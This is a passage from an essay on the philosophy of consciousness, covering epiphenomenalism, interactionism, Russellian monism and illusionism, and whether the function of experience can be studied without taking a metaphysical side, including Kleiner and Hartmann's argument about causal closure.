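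Another response is to question the argument's idea of causation. On one influential account, one thing causes another if manipulating the first would change the second. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) argues that the language of physics contains no such distinction between cause and effect, so closure cannot be defined on this account. But manipulating neurons does change behaviour, so a critic could restate the argument in terms of neurons and ask again what experience contributes.

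### Epiphenomenalism

Epiphenomenalists accept the exclusion argument. The philosopher Helen Yetter-Chappell defends their view from two claims, that physical things can completely explain physical things and that consciousness is not physical. She argues that Lego bricks will never become the feeling of pain, however many someone puts together. But a brain can still produce the feeling, as a flu virus produces symptoms. The psychologist Stan Klein writes in *Thoughts on the Scientific Study of Phenomenal Consciousness* (2020) that perhaps the most common position among psychologists and neuroscientists is that experiences are real but have no effects.

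On this view, experience has neither a selected-effect function nor a causal-role function in the body. Robinson and colleagues think property dualists must agree, unless they reject the causal closure of the physical world or allow an effect to have both a physical and a mental cause. Proof that experience is an adaptation would therefore refute this form of property dualism.

Yetter-Chappell still thinks experience is important. Experiences explain how she feels and give her life value, even though they don't move her limbs. On her view, experience could matter enormously to a person without having a biological function.

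The most serious objection to epiphenomenalism is that it seems to leave us unable to know about our own experiences. If pain does not cause anyone to say "I am in pain", a zombie with the same brain but no experiences would say so too. *The causal efficacy of consciousness* warns that neuroscientists would have to explain how we can know about something that never affects our neural circuits.

One reply is that the brain event that makes a person say they are in pain also causes the pain. Normally, the person would not say this without having recently been in pain, and that may be enough for knowledge. Yetter-Chappell replies that her beliefs belong to a conscious subject and not to a brain, so an unconscious twin would not share them. These replies may show that epiphenomenalists can know about their pains, but epiphenomenalism still implies that pain has never caused anyone to mention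 it.

Some people cite Benjamin Libet's experiments as evidence for epiphenomenalism. Libet asked volunteers to move whenever they felt the urge and to use a clock to note when the urge came. A change in their brain waves began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. This suggests that the urge may come too late to start the movement, but other experiences could still have effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the experiments do not even rule out that the urge influenced the volunteers' reports of it.

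### Interactionism

Interactionists agree that experience is non-physical but reject closure. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how an immaterial soul could move a body it cannot touch. Her question is less puzzling now that physicists accept causes that do not push or pull. Critics now more often object that this influence would violate the conservation of energy. But C. D. Broad suggested that a mind might redistribute energy within the brain without changing the total, and *In Defence of Interactionism* argues that some well-supported formulations of the law are compatible with interactionism.

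If interactionism is true, experience could have been an ordinary adaptation. Genes for brains that produce pain would have spread if pain made animals avoid injury. Popper thought Darwinians should regard the mind as similar to a bodily organ, and suggested that pain might be a warning signal. Interactionism does not guarantee that experience was an adaptation, because the effects of experience could have been neutral or harmful.

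Interactionists also have to accept that physical causes do not fully explain everything that happens in the brain. Supporters of closure think it very unlikely that neuroscientists will ever need a non-physical cause to fill a gap in their explanations, but interactionists can point out that many gaps remain. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) concludes that James's argument, dualism and panpsychism all suggest new dynamical laws associated with consciousness. It also mentions a proposal to look for departures from quantum theory on a quantum computer. If physicists found departures that depended on experience, closure would be in serious doubt, but biologists would still have to find out whether such departures had ever helped an animal survive.

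### Experience as the inner nature of matter

Bertrand Russell observed that physics describes how matter changes but not what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* gives mass and charge as examples, which physicists describe by how they dispose objects to move. Russellian monists believe these dispositions have an underlying nature that helps make up our experience. Panpsychists among them think this nature consists of very simple experiences. Others think it consists of ingredients that are not experiences themselves but can form them in the right arrangement.

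On either version, the inner nature of matter did not evolve. If it underlies charge, for example, it existed long before animals did. Evolution did change how matter is organised, so it might explain why animals feel pain and see colours. Similarly, selection explains the shape of a feather but not the nature of its atoms. A panpsychist would have to add that selection does not explain why experience exists at all, whereas on the other version the first experience could have appeared when brains arranged the ingredients in the right way.

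Panpsychists have no generally accepted account of how tiny experiences could combine into one person's toothache. William James pointed out that a group of subjects could apparently exist without forming a further subject, so panpsychists have to explain how this combination happens. Until they do, it is hard for them to say what selection favoured.

Russellian monists claim that, on their view, experience has effects without violating causal closure, because it belongs to the inner nature of physical causes. Howell (2014) objects that experiences might then be causes, but not because of how they feel. If the inner nature of negative charge had been different, electrons would have behaved the same way, and presumably the same animals would have evolved.

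Alter and Coleman, in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, reject this objection because causes in general do not have their effects by strict necessity, so the possibility of a substitute does not show that the actual inner nature does nothing. Their reply is fair, but more is needed to give the feeling of pain a function. Selection would have to favour an arrangement of matter because of how it feels, not just because of how it makes the animal move. Mørch's phenomenal powers would provide that link, but Russellian monism alone does not.

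### Illusionism

Illusionists deny that experience in the philosophers' sense exists. They think our brains give us the impression that pains and colours have special private qualities, but that nothing really has them. Blackmore and Troscianko list illusionism as one of four ways of thinking about how consciousness evolved, and conclude that anyone who accepts it should ask a different question about evolution. The obvious one is why brains evolved to create this impression.

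The exclusion argument poses no special problem here because, like any other brain process, the impression has effects. It makes people talk about the redness of red and puzzle over how to explain it. Selection could have favoured it for some effect on behaviour, or it could be a by-product of how brains track their own activity.

Humphrey similarly asks how our ancestors benefited from "having sensations dressed up in this surreal way". His answer, that it gave them a stronger sense of self, might work equally well if the special qualities of sensation were only apparent. But people who are certain that burns really hurt will think that explaining why burns merely seem to hurt doesn't explain the pain itself.

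## Whether function can be studied without taking a metaphysical side

Researchers who study what experience does usually want to get on with it without first deciding how mind relates to matter. Whether they can depends on what they are trying to stay neutral about. Someone who calls the study of function neutral might be making any of these claims:

- Researchers can gather data on the function of experience without holding a view of mind and matter.
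- They can say that experience causes something without holding such a view.
- If they discovered a function, the dispute between physicalists, dualists and everyone else would carry on exactly as before.

A team may be able to run an experiment without taking a view on how mind relates to matter, but still need such a view to say that experience caused the result.

### One sentence about pain

To test the claim that felt pain is needed for learned avoidance, we could imagine a drug that stops people feeling pain but leaves their nociceptors and reflexes working. Volunteers rest a hand on a metal plate that becomes very hot a few seconds after a blue light comes on. Those who took a placebo soon learn to lift their hands when they see the light. Those who took the drug pull away by reflex each time, report no pain, and never learn to lift their hands early.

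A physicalist, an interactionist and an epiphenomenalist could all accept this result and even the sentence stating it, but they would mean different things by that sentence.

| View | What the sentence means | Why the drugged volunteers do not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Learning to avoid the plate requires a certain brain process, and that process is the felt pain | The drug stops the process, which is to say that it stops the pain |
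| Interactionism | Learning requires a non-physical feeling that changes what the brain does next | The drug stops the brain producing the feeling, so the feeling cannot act on the brain |
| Epiphenomenalism | Learning requires a brain process that, by a law of nature, also produces pain | The drug stops the process, and the loss of the pain makes no further difference |

The epiphenomenalist agrees that nobody learns to avoid the plate without feeling pain, but denies that the pain causes the learning. Similarly, nobody can drive a car far without warming its engine, but the warmth doesn't turn the wheels.

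A better drug or a larger group of volunteers would not settle the disagreement. Hohwy and Seth (2020), in *Predictive processing as a systematic basis for identifying the neural correlates*, describe a related problem. Three brain states might occur in sequence whenever someone sees a face and correlate equally well with the experience, although only the middle one is its basis. One remedy is to interfere with each state separately, perhaps with optogenetics, which uses light to control particular neurons. Interfering with the earliest state should change the experience, while interfering with the last should not.

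Researchers might find out which brain process goes with pain. But to test whether the pain itself makes a difference, they would have to remove the pain and leave that process running. Physicalists think this is impossible because the process is the pain, and epiphenomenalists think the laws of nature prevent it.

The interactionist's version is different because it implies that some events in the brain lack a sufficient physical cause. In principle, neuroscientists could test this by recording every neuron in a volunteer's brain while she learned. If earlier physical events accounted for all the firing, that would count against interactionism. If some neurons fired without a sufficient physical cause, and did so only when she felt pain, that would count against physicalism and epiphenomenalism. Nobody can record a brain in nearly this much detail, and the drug experiment records far less.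 Even a perfect record could not show whether the physicalist or the epiphenomenalist is right, since they agree about every physical event.

Someone can be this pessimistic about experiments without being an epiphenomenalist. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) quotes Jonathan Birch's suggestion that doubts about studying consciousness scientifically often come from epiphenomenalism, on which experiences "leave no measurable imprint on the physical world". The paper replies that its own doubts are about what we can know and are consistent with many views of what consciousness is. Similarly, a physicalist can be sure that pain has effects and still admit that the result of the drug experiment would not convince an epiphenomenalist.

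Researchers cannot make a causal claim about experience and remain completely neutral on metaphysics. "People learn to avoid the plate because it hurts" contradicts epiphenomenalism, if "because" means what it usually does. The claim is neutral only between views on which experience has effects, and Zietsch intends his account of unpleasantness to be neutral in this way. Researchers who want to stay neutral about epiphenomenalism too have to make a claim about the brain instead, that the process accompanying pain causes the learning.

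### Whether a function would refute zombies

Fitch and colleagues think that discovering a function of experience could greatly affect the metaphysical dispute. What they call the "zombie hunch" is the intuition that a creature could behave exactly like a conscious being without experiencing anything. If the painfulness of pain is necessary for learning to avoid harmful things, a zombie will not learn to avoid them, and so will behave differently from a conscious being. They conclude that the hunch is false if experience has any function that nothing else could perform.

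Fitch and colleagues admit that this may beg the question, since the zombie thought experiment is supposed to show that experience is independent of behaviour. They answer that accepting that conclusion is giving up too soon, since life once seemed just as mysterious.

Their conclusion depends on what it means to say that a zombie "could" exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even dualists can agree that the laws of nature rule zombies out. If a law connects a certain brain process with pain, nobody in our world will ever have the process without the pain. The philosophical dispute is about whether zombies could have existed if the laws had been different. Finding that felt pain is necessary for learning under the actual laws does not settle that dispute.

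Similarly, Flanagan and Polger believe that intelligence is possible without experience, but they point out that creatures like us might still need it.

The philosopher Robert Kirk, in *Zapping the Zombies*, explains how someone can find zombies conceivable and still believe that experience has effects. An interactionist, for example, would expect our bodies to go wrong without feelings. Descartes thought that a human body without a mind might go on breathing, digesting and perhaps even singing, but would not behave in distinctively human ways. The interactionist can still imagine another world where physical causes produce all the effects that feelings have in ours. Creatures there would learn to avoid hot plates without feeling anything. Showing that pain has a function in our world is no evidence against that possibility.

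The usual definition of "conceivable" gives a simpler reason why an experiment cannot make zombies inconceivable. Something is conceivable in this sense if nobody can rule it out a priori, or by reasoning alone, and nobody can know the result of an experiment that way. Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, and they would say the same about water that is not H₂O.

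Kirk thinks that reasoning can rule zombies out. He imagines a zombie twin, Zob, and a change in the laws of Zob's world that makes the visual processes in Zob's brain produce moving pictures on the soles of his feet. The pictures match those processes in detail but never affect Zob, so he never notices them and none of his thoughts are about them. Kirk argues that if experiences had no effects, we could not notice or think about them either. Attending to an experience or comparing it with another requires changes in the brain, and experiences without effects could not contribute to those changes.

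Kirk concludes that the idea of experiences without effects is incoherent. He argues that zombies are incoherent too, because anyone who can conceive of them must also be able to conceive of experiences without effects. He admits that this step needs more argument than he gives it. Chalmers would also reject the comparison with the pictures, because he thinks people are directly acquainted with their experiences and do not need to be affected by them. But if Kirk is right, the zombie idea fails regardless of what anyone discovers about learning.

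Fitch and colleagues are right that finding a function for experience would have metaphysical consequences. If pain itself helps people learn, epiphenomenalism is false, and anyone who had inferred from the zombie intuition that experience is useless would have to give up that conclusion. But such a function is hard to establish. The drug experiment supports the physicalist's version of the sentence about pain only if we have already set aside the epiphenomenalist's version. Any result strong enough to change the dispute depends on an interpretation that one side rejects.

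### Function as a working hypothesis

One way to avoid this problem is to adopt the working hypothesis that experience does something and see where it leads, as Cabral-Calderin and her colleagues do in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*. A researcher can use a working hypothesis without believing it.

The hypothesis leads them to several more specific ones. Experience may help animals monitor their surroundings quickly with little mental effort, or give them a point of view that guides attention. They also discuss the ornithologist Richard Prum's proposal that a sense of beauty shaped sexual selection. Male bowerbirds build elaborate structures that may not indicate the males' health, and females choose mates whose structures they like. On this account, the females' preferences and the males' displays evolved together.

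An epiphenomenalist could do the same research. She could watch which structures the females choose, look for the brain activity behind the choice and compare related species. She would disagree only about whether the bird's pleasure in looking at a structure contributes to the choice, and none of these observations would show that it does. Adopting a working hypothesis is therefore a good defence of gathering data without a metaphysical view, but the hypothesis itself isn't neutral. Successful predictions about behaviour would not confirm the part that epiphenomenalists deny.

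Cabral-Calderin and her colleagues also say that without this assumption the study of consciousness could lose touch with biology. That seems too strong, since biologists can study by-products as well. The assumption is more useful as a source of questions.

### Seth's "real problem"

Anil Seth recommends setting the hard problem aside. In *The real problem* (2016), a post on his blog NeuroBanter, he writes that researchers can make progress on the material basis of consciousness without explaining why it exists at all. What he calls the real problem is how processes in the brain and body can "explain, predict and control properties of consciousness" (quoted in Technology Networks' *Beast Machines and Hallucination Networks*). He hopes that work on this question will eventually dissolve the hard problem without anyone having to solve it.

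Seth wants explanations as well as correlations. Hohwy and Seth give the example of a brain region that becomes active when someone consciously sees a striped patch. From that alone, we cannot tell what else would activate the region, or why the experience is the way it is. If the activity changed in step with the angle of the stripes the person saw, researchers could predict experiences they had not yet tested. In *Anil Seth on the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, an interview in The Montreal Review, Seth describes this as going beyond "brute correlation" towards explanation.

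Hohwy and Seth note that even dualists can accept the search for brain activity that accompanies experience as valid science, though they may doubt that it will reveal what experience ultimately is. Hohwy and Seth add that scientific theories of consciousness usually assume materialism, at least tacitly. This assumption seems to do little harm here, because physicalists, interactionists and epiphenomenalists can all use brain activity to predict what someone will experience.

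However, Seth's question is how the brain accounts for experience, whereas the question of function is what experience does. Epiphenomenalists can accept the first question, but they reject any answer to the second that gives experience effects. Setting the hard problem aside therefore does not help anyone stay neutral about function. In *Consciousness science* (2025), Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth treat function as a further question and say that researchers still disagree about which kinds of behaviour depend on experience.

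*Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) recommends postponing metaphysical choices until building a particular model. Its general framework takes no position on causal closure, so each model can assume or reject it. This works well until a model has to include an effect of experience. Someone who writes equations for how we learn to avoid a hot plate must decide whether the pain of touching it changes what happens in the brain, and if so, whether the pain is one of the physical variables or an addition to them.

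Views about mind and matter can also influence which data researchers collect. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) objects that these views now affect which experiments people are willing to run. In a milder example from Hohwy and Seth, theorists who think all experience is accessible tend to prefer experiments in which people report what they experience. This bias affects the choice of experiments, but other people can still use the results.

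### Kleiner and Hartmann's argument

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, argue that metaphysical assumptions still affect the experiments. They claim that no experiment can distinguish between two theories of consciousness if both respect causal closure.

They start with how scientists store their results. A hard disk holds data as a pattern of tiny magnetised regions, each pointing in one of two directions. Two disks cannot hold different data unless some of these regions differ. Ink on paper, the sound of a voice and the signal from a button work in the same way. Introspection is no exception, because scientists have to say or write down what they notice before anyone else can use it. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

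1. Physical events completely determine the recorded results of any experiment.
2. A theory that respects closure makes no change to what natural science implies about physical events.
3. Therefore any two such theories imply the same recorded results.
4. Therefore no experiment can favour one over the other.

Let P be all the physical events that natural science implies, and let d be the rule that maps physical events to the recorded data. Both theories include P, so both imply the same data, d(P).

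The problem might arise in a current project. Cleeremans and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that compares neurons in the visual cortex that are merely inactive with neurons that researchers have disabled using optogenetics. It tests a prediction of integrated information theory, which holds that experience depends on what neurons can do as well as what they are doing. If the disabled neurons would have stayed inactive anyway, the rest of the brain would receive the same signals, and the mouse would behave the same way whether or not its experience had changed. If its behaviour did change, disabling the neurons must have had some further physical effect, which supporters of other theories could also accept.

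Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that closure is unscientific and that researchers must abandon it. They think experimenters either tacitly assume that consciousness changes physical events or draw conclusions their results cannot support.

The argument is less damaging to ordinary experiments than it sounds. Kleiner and Hartmann define a theory as respecting closure only if everything it implies about physical events matches what natural science implies. But theorists can accept closure and still be wrong about the brain. In one large collaboration, supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory agreed in advance on what each theory predicted about brain activity. According to Cleeremans and colleagues, the results did not fully match either set of predictions. The results could have favored one theory over the other without anyone having to give up closure.

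Kleiner and Hartmann could reply that such experiments test only what the theories imply about the brain, not which brain activity is conscious. This reply has some merit, since Cleeremans and colleagues acknowledge that the agreed experiments did not directly test the core of either theory.

Even when two theories predict the same data, the data may support one of them better. Suppose one theorist identifies pain with early activity in the sensory areas, and another with a later process that leads people to say that something hurts. Volunteers take a drug that stops the later process but leaves the early activity alone, and they say that they feel no pain. The theorists agree about everything the drug does to the brain, but the first has to say that the volunteers are in pain and don't know it. Most people would prefer the second theory, because they assume that people can usually tell whether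 they are in pain. That assumption is reasonable, although no recording proves it.

Kleiner and Hartmann say that their argument does not apply to temperature, because a different theory of how temperature depends on particles would also imply something different about the particles. A physicalist can make a theory of pain more like a theory of temperature by including what pain does. If she says that pain is a certain brain process that normally causes people to say "that hurts", experimenters can check whether that process causes those words. If it doesn't, her theory is wrong. Kleiner and Hartmann recommend something similar when they ask theorists to explain how consciousness comes to determine what people report. A physicalist can do this without abandoning closure, because on her view the experience is one of the physical causes.

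Their case against closure itself is weaker. The main evidence for closure is the success of physics, and that evidence is just as good even if closure makes some questions about consciousness impossible to settle by experiment. It would be odd to reject closure because our experiments would be more informative if it were false.

The argument is still right that the physicalist's and the epiphenomenalist's versions of the sentence about pain imply the same data in the drug experiment and every other experiment, because both are consistent with closure. To treat those data as evidence about experience, researchers have to assume that what people say and do is a good guide to what they feel.

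People with very different views can make that assumption. A physicalist thinks the pain is part of what causes the report, an interactionist thinks it is a non-physical cause, and an epiphenomenalist thinks one brain process causes both the pain and the report. All three can trust the volunteers who say nothing hurts. So the claim that researchers can gather data without a metaphysical view holds up, though the other two claims of neutrality do not. A biologist who ran the drug experiment could report that people who feel no pain do not learn to avoid the plate, and everyone could use her result. If she added that they fail to learn because they feel no pain, an epiphenomenalist could fairly ask how she knew.
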